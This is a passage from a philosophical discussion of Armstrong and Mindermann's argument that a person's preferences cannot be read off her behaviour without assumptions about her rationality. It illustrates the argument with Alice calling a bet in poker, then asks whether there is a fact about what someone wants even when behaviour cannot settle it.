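An example from Armstrong and Mindermann favours the second answer. Alice is playing poker and has a very strong hand, but her opponent has been betting with great confidence. She calls, meaning that she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that his hand is better. Both accounts explain her call and make her perfectly rational. But if we could follow her thinking, we might find that it depended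 on the cards and not on his manner. It would then be hard to deny that she wanted the money.

Looking inside Alice's brain wouldn't remove the need for interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we would have to know which brain state represented her chance of winning, and brain states aren't labelled. We would probably identify that state by its causes and its effects on her behaviour, which would again require assumptions about her rationality. They also accept that we could normally find out what Alice wants by watching her on other occasions, such as when she knows her opponent's cards, but only because we already make many such assumptions about people.

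Neither answer seems right for every case. Nothing about Ruth could show that a concert is worth 0.7 to her and not 12, because the observer chose the scale. Bob and Bob* feel so different that there is surely a fact about which of them likes running more. The man who avoids the dentist could be either kind of case. If his thoughts, feelings and brain gave no more support to one account than to the other, it would be hard to say what the missing fact could be. But an observer shouldn't conclude that there is no fact just because behaviour can't settle the question.
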